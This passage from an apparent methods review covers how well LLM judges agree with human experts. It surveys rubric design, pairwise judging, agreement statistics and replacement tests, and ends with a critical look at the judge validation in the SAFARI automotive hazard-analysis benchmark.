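Other results are mixed, which helps explain the dispute. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compared overall scores with separate criteria for grading essays and for grading how well models followed instructions. It measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when the judge and the humans put the documents in the same order. On instruction-following, GPT-4o reached 0.54 with an overall score. With yes/no questions, it reached 0.46 when asked each question separately but only 0.17 when asked all of them at once, because it then answered "yes" too often. Splitting a rubric and asking about all the parts in one prompt may therefore be the worst of these options.

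On an essay task with a complicated overall rubric, GPT-4o agreed with human graders better on four of five separate criteria than on the overall score. On two essay tasks with simpler rubrics, it agreed with them less well on the separate criteria than on the overall score. The human scores used for comparison also differed, because people had graded each criterion separately. These results would make sense if splitting the score into criteria helps when the judge would otherwise have to weigh many considerations at once, and only adds noise when it would not.

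More consistent judges are not necessarily more accurate. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a model split and clarified rubrics without seeing human scores. The judges then agreed more with one another but no more with people. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) found that human graders of student answers in economics and medicine can agree on an overall score while disagreeing about its parts. Some disagreement between a judge and an expert on a single criterion may therefore just reflect how inconsistently people apply it.

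### The case for detailed criteria

The strongest evidence for splitting comes from business reports. *JADE* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for grading long reports on questions such as which suppliers a company should use. These questions can have several good answers, so the system does not use a reference answer. It combines fixed expert criteria with checks on each report's claims.

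Experts first wrote 17 reusable templates for the field in less than 15 person-days. The template on finding suppliers, for example, requires verifiable links and an estimate of freight and duties. For each question, the system selects the relevant templates, about five on average, and a model turns them into a weighted yes/no checklist. A serious flaw, such as recommending products outside the specified range, carries a weight of −15.

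A model then lists the report's main factual claims, and an agent checks them by searching the web. If a claim fails the check, every conclusion that depends on it gets zero, however persuasive it is. One report advised a clothing business to launch a coral pink coat, saying that Coral Pink was Pantone's colour of the year for 2026. The actual colour was a white called Cloud Dancer, so the advice got zero.

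The final score is the reasoning score multiplied by the evidence score. A report that earns 0.6 for reasoning and 0.9 for evidence gets 0.54, so a high score on one can't fully make up for a low score on the other.

Five experts graded 180 reports, and Lin and colleagues compared several versions of the judge with the experts' average, after dropping the highest and lowest grade for each report:

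| Judge | Correlation with experts |
|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.667 |
| Model-written checklist | 0.769 |
| Checklist with checks on the report's own claims | 0.786 |
| Checklist with expert templates | 0.844 |
| Full JADE | 0.858 |

Pairs of experts had an average correlation of 0.831. The average of several experts' scores is steadier than one expert's scores and therefore easier to match, so this figure does not mean that JADE outperformed the experts.

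The difference in tasks explains part of the conflict with RAND. An overall impression can miss many of the claims and requirements in a sourcing report, but it was what the essay graders wanted. Even a model-written checklist helped with the business reports, while model-written criteria did harm on the RAND benchmarks. The comparison is complicated by the different measures used, because RAND's error measure penalizes scores that are consistently too high and correlation does not.

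Who wrote the criteria seems to matter at least as much. In JADE, the expert templates raised the correlation from 0.769 to 0.844. Adding the claim checks and the rest of the system raised it by only another 0.014. Web verification more than doubled the cost, from about 6 to 13 cents per report, while an overall score cost about a cent or less. RAND tested decomposition without expert-written parts, so its results are weak evidence about a checklist written by a safety engineer.

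JADE also did poorly where a good answer depended on particular facts. On sports questions, many of which required a fixed list of names, its scores had a correlation of 0.48 with those from expert rubrics, which could be due to chance because there were only 15 questions. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, the rank correlation was only 0.23. It rose to 0.53 when the researchers removed the fifth of cases on which JADE and the expert checklists disagreed most, but removing the worst disagreements will improve almost any correlation. In both tests, a model had summarised the templates from existing rubrics, so templates written by experts might have done better.

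Hazard analysis resembles both kinds of task, since the search for hazards is open-ended but the rating of a single hazard can depend on one fact. For a single entry, a short expert-written checklist of those facts looks like the best choice, with a separate question to the judge about each one. For a whole analysis, JADE's rule about failed claims is worth copying. For example, a safety argument that relies on an emergency brake should earn no points if the truck has no such brake. The judge would need the design documents to check this, because a web search cannot establish whether the truck has the brake.

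### Scoring a document or choosing between two

Pairwise judging avoids weights. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared it with rubric scoring on 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, a set of legal assignments from the legal AI company Harvey. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers that it was instructed to make excellent, good or intermediate in areas such as analytical depth and precision.

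The researchers recruited 51 lawyers, who alternated between the two methods. On one task a lawyer scored three answers with Harvey's existing rubric, which the lawyers had not written, and on the next chose the better answer in each of three pairs. The study measured how often each method recovered the intended order of quality. It cannot show how often a lawyer's scores and preferences agree, because no lawyer used both methods on the same task.

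The lawyers preferred the answer from the higher level 66.9% of the time, while their rubric scores favoured it 54.2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Pooling the judgments for each task, from about 17 lawyers per method, widened the gap. The average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for preferences and 0.150 for rubric scores, so the two methods must therefore often have ranked the same three levels differently. Preferences took a median of 1.9 minutes each, and rubric scores took 4.7.

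This is a poor result for the rubrics, but the intended order is an imperfect measure of quality. The better answers were generally longer. When the researchers reversed which answer was longer and asked lawyers to judge again, they estimated that about two-thirds of the preference advantage over chance was associated with length. Longer answers may treat exceptions more carefully, which lawyers rightly value, or they may just look thorough, and the study can't separate these explanations.

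The rubrics may also have measured whether answers included the required legal points more than how well they handled them. If most answers included those points, this could explain why answers from different levels earned the same score in about three-quarters of the comparisons on single criteria. A checklist for hazard analyses could likewise give two sets of causes the same score when one is much better thought out.

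When GPT-5.4 replaced the lawyers, its preferences also recovered the intended order better than its rubric scores did. Its order matched the lawyers' only loosely, with an average rank correlation of 0.375 for preferences and 0.200 for rubrics. Negative points were part of the problem with its rubric scores. GPT-5.4 gave better answers more positive points, but its deductions cancelled the gain. Removing the deductions substantially improved its ordering but made little difference to the lawyers'. Perhaps a longer answer gives a model more to penalize. A penalty that works for human graders needs to be tested separately with the model judge.

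The result of pairwise judging can depend on the order in which the judge sees the documents. More importantly for safety work, it does not show whether the winner is good enough or what its author should fix. Comparing every new analysis with one that experts consider barely acceptable could help show whether it is good enough. Preferences could also be used to check a rubric. If engineers regularly prefer the analysis with the lower score, the criteria or their weights are probably wrong.

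### The effect of the scale and the prompt

Two judges with the same criteria can still give different scores if their rating scales differ. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models rate single sentences for toxicity and for how positive or negative they were. They used four scales (1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100) and three levels of detail in the prompt. They converted all the scores to the 1-to-7 scale and compared them with the average human rating.

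Most designs worked well, and a judge's mean score differed from the human one by only 0.11 points on average. But for toxicity, changing the scale alone could move the mean by up to 0.93 points. Most of this shift came from the −3 to 3 scale, on which judges rated sentences as too toxic. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that the judges treated 0 as "neutral" rather than as the midpoint of the scale. Among the other scales, the choice moved toxicity scores by only 0.07 points on average. Longer prompts that explained the levels also reduced the problem.

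Scores can also hide smaller differences between documents, because models often give many of them the same whole number. Huynh and colleagues avoided this by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. If a judge gives a 60% probability to 3, 30% to 4 and 10% to 5, the calculated score is 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 5 = 3.5 rather than 3. This separates a firm 3 from a 3 that was nearly a 4, but it only works if the model's developer makes the probabilities available.

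In a second experiment, Vaugrante and Hagendorff gave the judges 600 very difficult questions with their correct answers, and asked whether a model's answer to each was right. The judges were 96.5% accurate on average, and the amount of detail in the prompt hardly affected their accuracy. But the share of their errors in which they accepted a wrong answer fell from 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the most detailed one. The researchers called this share "leniency", which is narrower than a general tendency to score higher than experts.

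A judge with 96.5% accuracy makes only about 21 errors on 600 questions. Typically, about 17 of these would be wrong acceptances with the short prompt and about 11 with the long one. The difference between models was larger than the difference between prompts. On questions where nearly all the judges agreed, some models' errors were all wrong acceptances, while others' were all wrong rejections.

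Because accuracy barely changed, Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend minimal prompts and cheaper models. This is sensible when both types of error are equally harmful. In a safety review, accepting a deficient analysis is usually much worse than sending back a sound one, so a stricter prompt would be worth using even if it left accuracy unchanged.

The tasks in these experiments are far simpler than grading an expert document. A one-sentence text has no missing hazard for a judge to overlook, and the question-answering judges already had the correct answer. The judges' own consensus also determined most of the labels in that experiment, so their accuracy may look better than it would under an independent check. The 0.93-point shift is therefore not an estimate of the shift to expect when judges grade a hazard analysis.

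In hazard analyses too, design choices probably matter more when the right answer is less clear. Two judges that differed only in their model gave different verdicts on 4.1% of all the questions, but on 36.5% of the ambiguous ones. Experts' disagreements over hazard analyses suggest that many of those judgments are also ambiguous. A developer can measure the effect of design choices by grading the same set of analyses on two scales and with two prompts, then counting how many switch between acceptance and rejection.

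## How agreement between a judge and experts is measured

A developer choosing between two scales or two prompts has to measure which one brings the judge's grades closer to the experts'. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical studies, lists nine measures in common use. The same judge can do well on one measure and badly on another, because it can rank documents in the same order as an expert without giving any of them the same score.

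### What each statistic measures

Suppose an expert scores four hazard analyses 1, 2, 3 and 4 out of 5. A judge scores the same analyses 2, 3, 4 and 5, one point higher each time.

| Statistic | Question | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | How often do the two give the same score? | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | How much more often do they match than chance would produce? | −0.23 |
| Cohen's kappa, quadratic weights | The same, with partial credit for near misses | 0.71 |
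| Krippendorff's alpha | How well do any number of raters agree, beyond chance? | 0.71 |
| Intraclass correlation | How much of the variation in scores comes from the documents? | 0.77 or 1 |
| Pearson's r | Do the two sets of scores follow a straight line? | 1 |
| Spearman's rho | Do the two rank the documents alike? | 1 |
| Kendall's tau | How many more pairs of documents do they order the same way than the opposite way? | 1 |
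| Mean absolute error | How far apart are the scores on average? | 1 point |

The correlations in the r, rho and tau rows are perfect, yet the judge never gives the same score as the expert. The judge ranks the four analyses as well as the expert does. But if a company accepts every analysis that the judge scores 3 or more, it will accept one that the expert would have rejected. A developer who noticed the constant error could subtract a point from every score, but the correlations don't show that error. The mean absolute error shows the size of the gap but not its direction. The average signed difference, here +1, shows whether the judge is lenient or strict.

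Pearson's r divides the covariance of the two sets of scores by their standard deviations:

$r = \dfrac{\text{cov}(x, y)}{s_x s_y}$

Adding a point to every score, or doubling them all, leaves r unchanged. Spearman's rho applies the same formula to the documents' ranks. Kendall's tau compares every pair of documents:

$\tau = \dfrac{C - D}{C + D}$

Here $C$ is the number of pairs both raters put in the same order, and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. If a judge swaps the top two of five documents and otherwise agrees with the expert, nine of the ten pairs match and tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Spearman's rho for the same swap is 0.9, so one study's tau is not directly comparable with another's rho.

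The intraclass correlation splits the variance of the scores into parts that come from the documents, from constant differences between raters, and from everything else:

$\text{ICC} = \dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{documents}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{documents}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$

This version gives 0.77 in the example. Some researchers leave out the rater term, which raises the result to 1 because the constant one-point gap no longer counts. Researchers therefore need to state which version they used.

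Scores can have a high intraclass correlation and still include large errors on individual documents. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Agreement of Rubric-Guided LLM Scoring Versus Human Grading* (2026), ChatGPT and two instructors scored 930 student answers on a 15-point scale. The intraclass correlation between ChatGPT's scores and the instructors' average was 0.76. The scores differed by 1.6 points on average, and the limits of agreement, which should contain about 95% of the differences, ran from −4.2 to +4.0 points. ChatGPT was neither lenient nor strict overall, but a four-point error could easily change a student's grade.

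### Allowing for chance

Two raters will sometimes match by luck. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

$\kappa = \dfrac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matches, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance if each rater assigned ratings at random but kept the same overall proportion of each.

If experts reject 5 of 100 analyses and a judge passes all 100, the judge agrees with the experts 95% of the time. But because the judge passes everything and the experts pass 95%, chance alone would also produce 95% agreement, so kappa is (0.95 − 0.95)/(1 − 0.95) = 0. That score is fair, because the judge missed all 5 analyses the experts rejected. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a large evaluation of judges, calls the gap between exact agreement and kappa "kappa deflation".

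Researchers disagree about how well kappa works when one label is much more common than the others. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) uses kappa for its robustness to this imbalance. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns that the imbalance can make kappa and alpha low or unstable even when judges often agree, so it also reports raw agreement.

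Both have a point. Take a judge that correctly rejects 90% of bad analyses and correctly passes 90% of good ones:

- If 50 of 100 analyses are bad, agreement is 90% and kappa is 0.80.
- If 10 of 100 are bad, agreement is still 90%, but kappa is 0.59.

Kappa exposes a judge that passes every document, but a developer can't compare a kappa from a test set full of planted errors with one from routine work, because the two can differ even when the judge is equally good on both. For a safety review, the most useful addition is a count of the bad documents the judge caught and the good ones it rejected.

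On a scale with several levels, ordinary kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as badly as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa gives credit for being close:

$\kappa_w = 1 - \dfrac{D_o}{D_e}$

With quadratic weights, $D_o$ is the average squared gap between the two raters' scores for the same document, and $D_e$ is the average squared gap expected by chance. For the judge that is always one point high, these are 1 and 3.5, which gives a kappa of 0.71. Linear weights use the gap itself instead of its square, and the same scores give a kappa of only 0.33. A reader who sees "weighted kappa" without the type of weights therefore can't tell how good the agreement was.

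Krippendorff's alpha has the same form, but it estimates chance by pooling everyone's ratings. It can handle more than two raters, different kinds of scale and missing ratings, which is useful when each expert has time to review only some of the documents.

### The expert ceiling

Experts disagree with one another too, so a judge's agreement with them means little unless the reader knows how well the experts agree on the same documents, which is called the expert ceiling. In *DeepSurvey* (2026), a study of automatically written literature surveys, the average kappa was 0.65 between the judge and an expert and 0.70 between pairs of experts, so the judge agreed with experts nearly as well as they agreed with one another. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compares its judge with all ten pairs that five experts can form. This is better than using a single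 average because it also shows how much agreement varies among the experts.

A comparison with experts can also show that a judge is worse than it seems. In *Tiny Moves* (Dobrowolska, Hintzen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models refine biological hypotheses, two senior experts and GPT-4o checked model-written descriptions of 27 steps in biochemical pathways. The experts used the same instructions as the judge and did not see its answers or each other's. They agreed with each other almost perfectly on whether a description named the right starting molecules, with an alpha of 0.93, but the judge's alpha with them was only 0.41 and 0.49. Without a measure of agreement between the experts, a reader could have attributed the judge's low agreement to a difficult task.

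The researchers then asked the experts about the disagreements. The judge had been too lenient when a description mentioned the parts of a molecular complex but not the complex itself, and too strict when it named one member of a protein family instead of the family. The experts apparently shared conventions that were missing from the instructions. The same could easily happen with hazard analyses, where engineers may agree on when a specific failure counts as an example of a general one without stating the rule.

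Agreement between experts, which serves as the ceiling for a judge, can itself be unreliable. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners and three models graded the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. The average weighted kappa was 0.47 between pairs of examiners and 0.71 between pairs of models, though higher agreement doesn't make the models better graders. Most of the difference in agreement came from three disputed answers to one question. Without them, the examiners' alpha was 0.73 and the models' was 0.79.

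Inconsistent experts also lower a judge's correlation, even if the judge is excellent. If the experts' errors are independent of the judge's, the usual formula is

$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R_{\text{judge}} \times R_{\text{expert}}}$

Each $R$ is a reliability, which is 1 if a rater's scores contain no random error. Suppose two equally reliable experts' scores have a correlation of 0.64, which makes each expert's reliability 0.64. A flawless judge's scores would then have a correlation of √0.64 = 0.80 with either expert's scores. The correlation would rise to about 0.94 with the average of four such experts, because their random errors partly cancel out.

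The word "ceiling" is therefore slightly misleading. A good judge can correlate better with an expert than a second expert does, because the second expert's random errors lower the correlation between the two experts. As with JADE, an average of several experts is also easier to match than a single expert. In the study of student answers, ChatGPT's intraclass correlation with the instructors' average was higher than the instructors' correlation with each other on all five criteria. Because ChatGPT was compared with an average, this is weak evidence that it was the better grader. Comparing single graders is fairer. On the total score, ChatGPT's correlations with the two instructors were 0.70 and 0.77, while the instructors' correlation with each other was 0.82.

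### Single documents and whole systems

A judge can be unreliable on single documents and still accurately rank the systems that wrote them. If it overrates some of a system's documents and underrates others, many of the errors cancel out in the system's average score. With 20 documents per system, averaging shrinks independent random errors by a factor of √20, or about 4.5. Averaging does not reduce the error caused by a consistent preference for one system's style.

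In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) had nine models play the controller on a real flight around San Francisco Bay. GPT-5.5 judged the replies, with the real controller's reply as one example of a correct answer, and an expert scored 180 of them. The rank correlation between the judge's and the expert's scores for overall quality was 0.67 across individual replies and 0.86 across the nine models' average scores.

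Even ROUGE, which only counts shared words, shows this pattern. Its rank correlation with the expert was 0.34 for single replies and 0.81 for the models. Ranking systems correctly is therefore fairly easy, and it is weak evidence that a judge can grade a single document.

The figure of 0.86 is also uncertain because it comes from nine points, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.46 to 0.97. For every model, the expert's sample contained ten replies that the judge had rated highly, five in the middle and five poorly. Using the same mix for each model must have pushed their average judge scores close together, so the ranking depended on small differences. The Pearson correlation for the models was only 0.69, slightly below the 0.71 for single replies.

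Benchmark builders may only need a judge that ranks systems well, but an engineer who has to approve one hazard analysis needs to know how well the judge agrees with experts on individual documents.

### How the design of a study changes the result

The air traffic control expert could see the judge's scores while grading, because the scoring sheet showed them next to the blank fields. Ghazanfari and colleagues acknowledge that this probably inflated the agreement. People tend to stay close to a number they have just seen, especially when they are unsure. The weighted kappa of 0.60 is therefore probably an optimistic estimate of how well the judge would agree with experts who had not seen its scores.

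The expert saw the judge's scores but still scored the replies 0.79 points higher on average. The gap was 0.40 points on replies the judge had rated highly and 1.44 on those it had rated worst. Ghazanfari and colleagues conclude that the judge is harsh on bad output, which is the safer way for a safety check to err. Part of this pattern would be expected with any judge, because replies chosen for their low scores will include more that the judge underrated than overrated.

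It is also unclear whether the judge or the expert was right. One model told the pilot about traffic approaching a runway that nobody had mentioned. The judge gave the reply 1 for freedom from invented facts, and the expert gave it 5. Because the study used only one expert, it has no measure of agreement between experts to use as a ceiling, and we can't tell whether a second controller would have agreed with the judge.

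A second design has experts review the judge's verdicts instead of grading the documents. *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (Thomas, Shum and colleagues, 2026) used this design for answers about shipping dangerous goods by sea. Two experts read 100 of the judge's scores with its explanations and rated their agreement with each score on a scale of 1 to 5. One expert accepted 74% of the scores and the other 71%, where acceptance means a rating of 4 or 5.

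This is an easier test for a judge than blind grading. An expert who would have given an answer a 3 may still accept a 4 that comes with a sensible reason. The acceptance rate is also not corrected for chance. If most answers were good, a judge that gave every answer a 4 might do nearly as well. Even so, the experts accepted fewer than three quarters of the scores.

Another mismatch is that the experts reviewed the judge's scores from 1 to 5 for qualities such as completeness and clarity, but the benchmark's results depend on the same judge's separate verdict on whether an answer is correct, partly correct or incorrect. An expert might accept a high clarity score for an answer that gives the wrong place to stow a container. The study is therefore better evidence for the judge's general competence than for the benchmark's results.

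Kappa is hard to interpret without the raw figures behind it, as the two experts' agreement with each other shows. Their quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.79 on whether to accept a score, but 0.12 on whether an explanation was precise, plausible or incorrect. They chose the same label for 66% of the explanations, but both used "precise" for about three-quarters of them, so chance alone would have produced 61% agreement.

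Sample size matters as much as blinding. For a correlation, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty is to convert r to

$z = \tfrac{1}{2} \ln \dfrac{1 + r}{1 - r}$

then add and subtract $1.96/\sqrt{n - 3}$, where $n$ is the number of documents, and convert both ends back. A correlation of 0.80 on 180 independent documents has a 95% interval of about 0.74 to 0.85.

*Enginuity* (Kumar, Motiyani and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of questions about engineering diagrams from military repair manuals. To check the judges, one expert scored 15 short answers. The Pearson correlation between the judges' scores and the expert's was 0.67, almost the same as in the air traffic control study. With only 15 answers, however, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.24 to 0.88, so the judges could be nearly useless or very good. Kumar and colleagues say the result supports their method, but 15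 answers are too few to show that. The linearly weighted kappa was 0.40, which can't be compared with the 0.60 in the air traffic control study because that study used quadratic weights.

Counting documents can also overstate the evidence. The 180 air traffic control replies came from a single flight with 36 exchanges, so many of them answered the same radio call. If a judge misunderstands one call, it may misgrade every reply to it. Likewise, 180 entries from six hazard analyses provide less evidence than 180 entries from 180 different systems, so the true interval is wider than the one calculated with the formula.

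Correlations tend to be higher when a sample includes both terrible and excellent work, because the differences are easy to see. Kumar and colleagues chose three answers at each of the judge's five score levels, and the air traffic control sample deliberately included extra poor replies. Such samples are a sensible way to test whether a judge recognises bad work, but the resulting correlation won't hold for a set of competent drafts. The air traffic control judge's rank correlation with the expert was 0.20 when only the replies it had rated highly were counted. The same caution applies to the correlations reported for SAFARI.

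### Testing whether a judge can replace an expert

None of these statistics determines how much agreement is enough. The labels that researchers attach to kappa, such as "substantial", are only conventions. In the most common convention, "substantial" starts at 0.61. Ghazanfari and colleagues call the air traffic control judge's 0.60 substantial, although it is just below that threshold.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test with a yes-or-no result. It leaves out one human rater at a time and checks whether the judge or the omitted rater agrees more closely with the rest. The test needs at least three human raters and between 50 and 100 items.

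Suppose experts A, B and C give an analysis 4, 3 and 2, and the judge gives it 3. To compare the judge with A, the researchers check how far each is from the other two experts' scores, 3 and 2. The judge is zero and one point away, and A is one and two points away, so the judge is closer. The researchers repeat this for every document, then calculate the share on which the judge is at least as close as A and the share on which A is at least as close as the judge, counting ties in both.

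The judge can do slightly worse than A and still win, because the test subtracts an allowance from A's share to reflect the higher cost of human ratings. Calderon and colleagues set this allowance at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers. If the judge is at least as close on 68 of 100 documents and expert A on 72, the gap of 0.04 is far enough below 0.2 for the judge to win. Researchers then repeat the comparison for B and C, correcting for multiple comparisons. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the experts.

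The results vary sharply with the task. Without examples in the prompt, none of six models from the GPT-4o generation passed the test on expert comparisons from MT-Bench, the source of the well-known 80% figure. On skin-lesion images, every model tested passed on criteria about colour but did poorly on criteria about shape. A developer should therefore run the test separately for each criterion in a rubric. A judge might be able to replace an engineer in checking whether an entry names the people at risk, but not in checking whether the causes it gives are plausible.

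The allowance is the weak point for safety work because it is largest for experts, whose judgments often matter most. It is larger for them because they cost the most. Calderon and colleagues note that high-stakes fields can require the judge to win against more than half of the experts. Reducing the allowance would also be sensible, but it would require more documents.

The test also requires the same people to rate many of the same items, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a successor to the earlier test, removes this requirement. It draws three human ratings for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and compares the mixed panel's alpha with the human panel's. It repeats this for hundreds of random resamples of the items. The judge passes if the replacement increases disagreement (1 minus alpha) by less than 10% in at least 95% of the resamples.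 For example, if the experts' alpha is 0.70, the mixed panel's must stay above about 0.67.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. The number rose to 95 when each judge could use whichever prompt worked best, but trying up to five prompts also gives a judge more chances to pass by luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. No model passed on a dataset about loneliness, where the human alpha was 0.90 and the best mixed panel reached 0.61.

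There is some evidence that the test gives the right answers. On an image dataset with known correct labels, eight of the nine set-ups that were at least as accurate as the human raters passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. About 100 items were often enough for the test.

How much a pass means still depends on the experts. When they barely agree, replacing one of them with the judge has little effect on agreement, and in simulations a judge that answered at random could pass once the human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when the human alpha is at least 0.2. High agreement can also mislead, because if all the engineers overlook the same hazard, a judge that overlooks it too will look like a perfect replacement.

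Running either test on whole hazard analyses would require three engineers to review at least 50 analyses each, and each review could take hours. Testing the judge on single entries is more realistic, provided that the entries come from many different systems.

### When more than one rating is right

All of these methods treat a difference between two ratings as someone's error. Guerdan and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, point out that many items have several correct ratings. For example, raters may reasonably disagree about whether a reply is helpful because some value brevity and others value detail. The usual method reduces the experts' ratings to one "gold" label and counts how often the judge matches it, which hides this disagreement.

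Hazard ratings can have the same problem. An engineer might find two levels of controllability equally defensible for the forklift on the wet ramp, but the form has room for only one.

Suppose that experts rate 100 such entries. On 60 of them only one rating is defensible, and on the other 40 there are two. Now compare two judges:

- The first always gives a defensible rating. It matches the experts on all 60 clear entries and, by luck, on half of the 40 ambiguous ones.
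- The second gets 20 of the 60 clear entries wrong. On the ambiguous ones it has the same habit as the experts, such as always choosing the higher level, so it matches them on all 40.

Both judges agree with the experts 80% of the time, but only the second gives indefensible ratings, on a fifth of the entries. Kappa would not reliably distinguish them either, because it is based on the same matches.

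Guerdan and colleagues stress that how researchers collect ratings matters. Researchers can let experts mark every rating they would accept, and count the judge as wrong only when its rating is outside that set. The first judge would then score 100% and the second 80%. This takes more of the experts' time, and an expert who accepts almost any rating would make every judge score well. Researchers would therefore need to report how many ratings the experts accepted per entry, along with the judge's score.

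## A worked case: grading automotive hazard analyses

The SAFARI benchmark applies reference-anchored judging to real engineering documents. Wu and colleagues published it in September 2026 to test how well language models carry out a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) under ISO 26262. They describe its judge as the first reference-anchored judge for this task whose scores correlate highly with those of experts. That correlation is the main evidence for trusting the text scores.

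### From an industrial record to a score

SAFARI contains 3,000 cases from industrial HARA records, with identifying details removed. Every case concerns the same malfunction, in which the vehicle produces unrequested drive force or torque. The cases differ in the situation they describe, including the type of road, the weather, the speeds, the distance to another road user and whether a driver is present.

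The tested models first describe the hazardous event in their own words, including who is at risk. They then rate its severity, exposure and controllability, which together determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), and estimate how long after the fault an accident could happen. Only the description needs a judge, because software can compare a rating with the expert's label.

Doing well on both tasks doesn't show that a model can find hazards, because SAFARI supplies the malfunction and the scenario. Fraunhofer IKS notes in *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* that compiling a sufficiently comprehensive set of hazardous events typically takes expert workshops and several review cycles.

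The experts' own entries serve as the references. Reviewers checked them, with agreement of roughly 90%. This suggests the references are sound, but it doesn't show how consistently engineers would grade a model's text against them. Two engineers can both approve a reference and still disagree about how many marks an answer should lose for leaving out part of it.

The judge is Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max. It compares the model's text with the expert reference and gives a score from 1 to 5 on each of four dimensions, which include hazard logic and persons at risk. Wu and colleagues then rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1. If 1 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 1, the conversion is

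$\text{rescaled score} = \dfrac{\text{score} - 1}{4}$

so a 2 becomes 0.25 and a 4 becomes 0.75.

Keeping the dimensions separate is a good decision, because full marks for persons at risk then can't hide a zero for hazard logic.

The choice of judge makes the scores harder to reproduce. When Alibaba released a preview of the judge model in April 2026, Qwen Team's *Qwen3.6-Max-Preview* (2026) described it as still under active development. Anyone who grades new systems with a later version should first check that it gives the original outputs the same scores. Otherwise, an apparent improvement in hazard analysis could be due to a change in the judge.

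### How closely the judge matched the engineers

To validate the judge, certified engineers scored 180 model outputs. Spearman's rho between their scores and the judge's ranged across dimensions from 0.807, for hazard logic, to 0.951. These correlations are high for open-ended text. The air traffic control judge reached 0.67 on single replies, measured against an expert who could see its scores.

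Wu and colleagues report no confidence intervals, but the formula from the previous section gives rough ones. With 180 independent outputs, the 95% interval would be about 0.75 to 0.85 for hazard logic and 0.93 to 0.96 for the best dimension, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

The real intervals could be wider if several outputs were for the same scenario. The formula also assumes no tied scores, but a five-point scale produces many ties. Pohle, Wermuth and Weiß (2025), in *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations*, derive intervals that allow for ties and provide software to calculate them, so the problem with ties would be easy to fix.

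The missing information about the engineers is more serious. Wu and colleagues do not report how many engineers scored the outputs, whether they could see the judge's scores, or how well they agreed with one another. Without a measure of the engineers' agreement, there is no expert ceiling, so readers can't tell whether 0.807 is close to the best possible result or well below it.

The correlations do limit how inconsistent the engineers could have been, provided they worked independently of the judge. By the reliability formula given earlier, a correlation of 0.951 is possible only if the engineers' scores have a reliability of at least 0.951² = 0.90, even if the judge is flawless. If each output had one score from one engineer, two such engineers would have to correlate with each other at about 0.90 at least.

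That is possible for a simple question, such as whether two texts name the same people, but it would be surprising for a judgment that needs more interpretation. If the engineers could see the judge's scores, the calculation would no longer hold, because some of the agreement could come from copying. A second group of engineers who scored even 50 of the outputs without seeing any earlier scores would provide both a ceiling and a check for copying.

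### The check for family bias

The models under test included Qwen3.5-397B, from the same developer as the judge, Qwen3.6-Max. A judge may overrate models from its own developer, so Wu and colleagues repeated the validation with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the judge. GPT-5.5's correlations with the engineers differed from those of Qwen3.6-Max by at most 0.027.

This is good evidence that the protocol works with more than one model. It is weaker evidence against favouritism, because favouring one system barely changes a judge's correlation across all outputs. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of one point and the judge adds half a point to every output from one of nine equally represented models. If the favoured model is otherwise typical, a correlation of 0.90 would fall only to about 0.89. That drop is smaller than 0.027, but the extra half point is 0.125 on the rescaled score, which could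 easily change a model's rank.

GPT-5.5 was also one of the tested models, so using it as a judge created the same conflict of interest. A more direct check would be to subtract the engineers' average score from the judge's average for each tested model. If Qwen3.6-Max overscored only Qwen models, and GPT-5.5 only itself, the difference would be higher for those models. The researchers could already estimate this from the 180 outputs, but only roughly, since there are around 20 per model.

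### A pair of correlations that do not fit together

For hazard logic, the agreement table gives a Kendall's tau of 0.876 and a rho of 0.807, which is odd because tau is usually the lower of the two. Under the formulas that Xu, Hou and colleagues give in *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (2010), a large sample of bivariate normal data with a rho of 0.807 would have a tau of about 0.61.

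Other data can behave differently, but only up to a point. Schreyer, Paulin and Trutschnig (2015), in *On the exact region determined by Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho*, study how far apart the two coefficients can be. One of the limits they start from is an inequality that Daniels proved in 1950 for scores without ties:

$|3\tau - 2\rho| \le 1$

The hazard-logic figures give 3 × 0.876 − 2 × 0.807 = 1.014, which is just over the limit.

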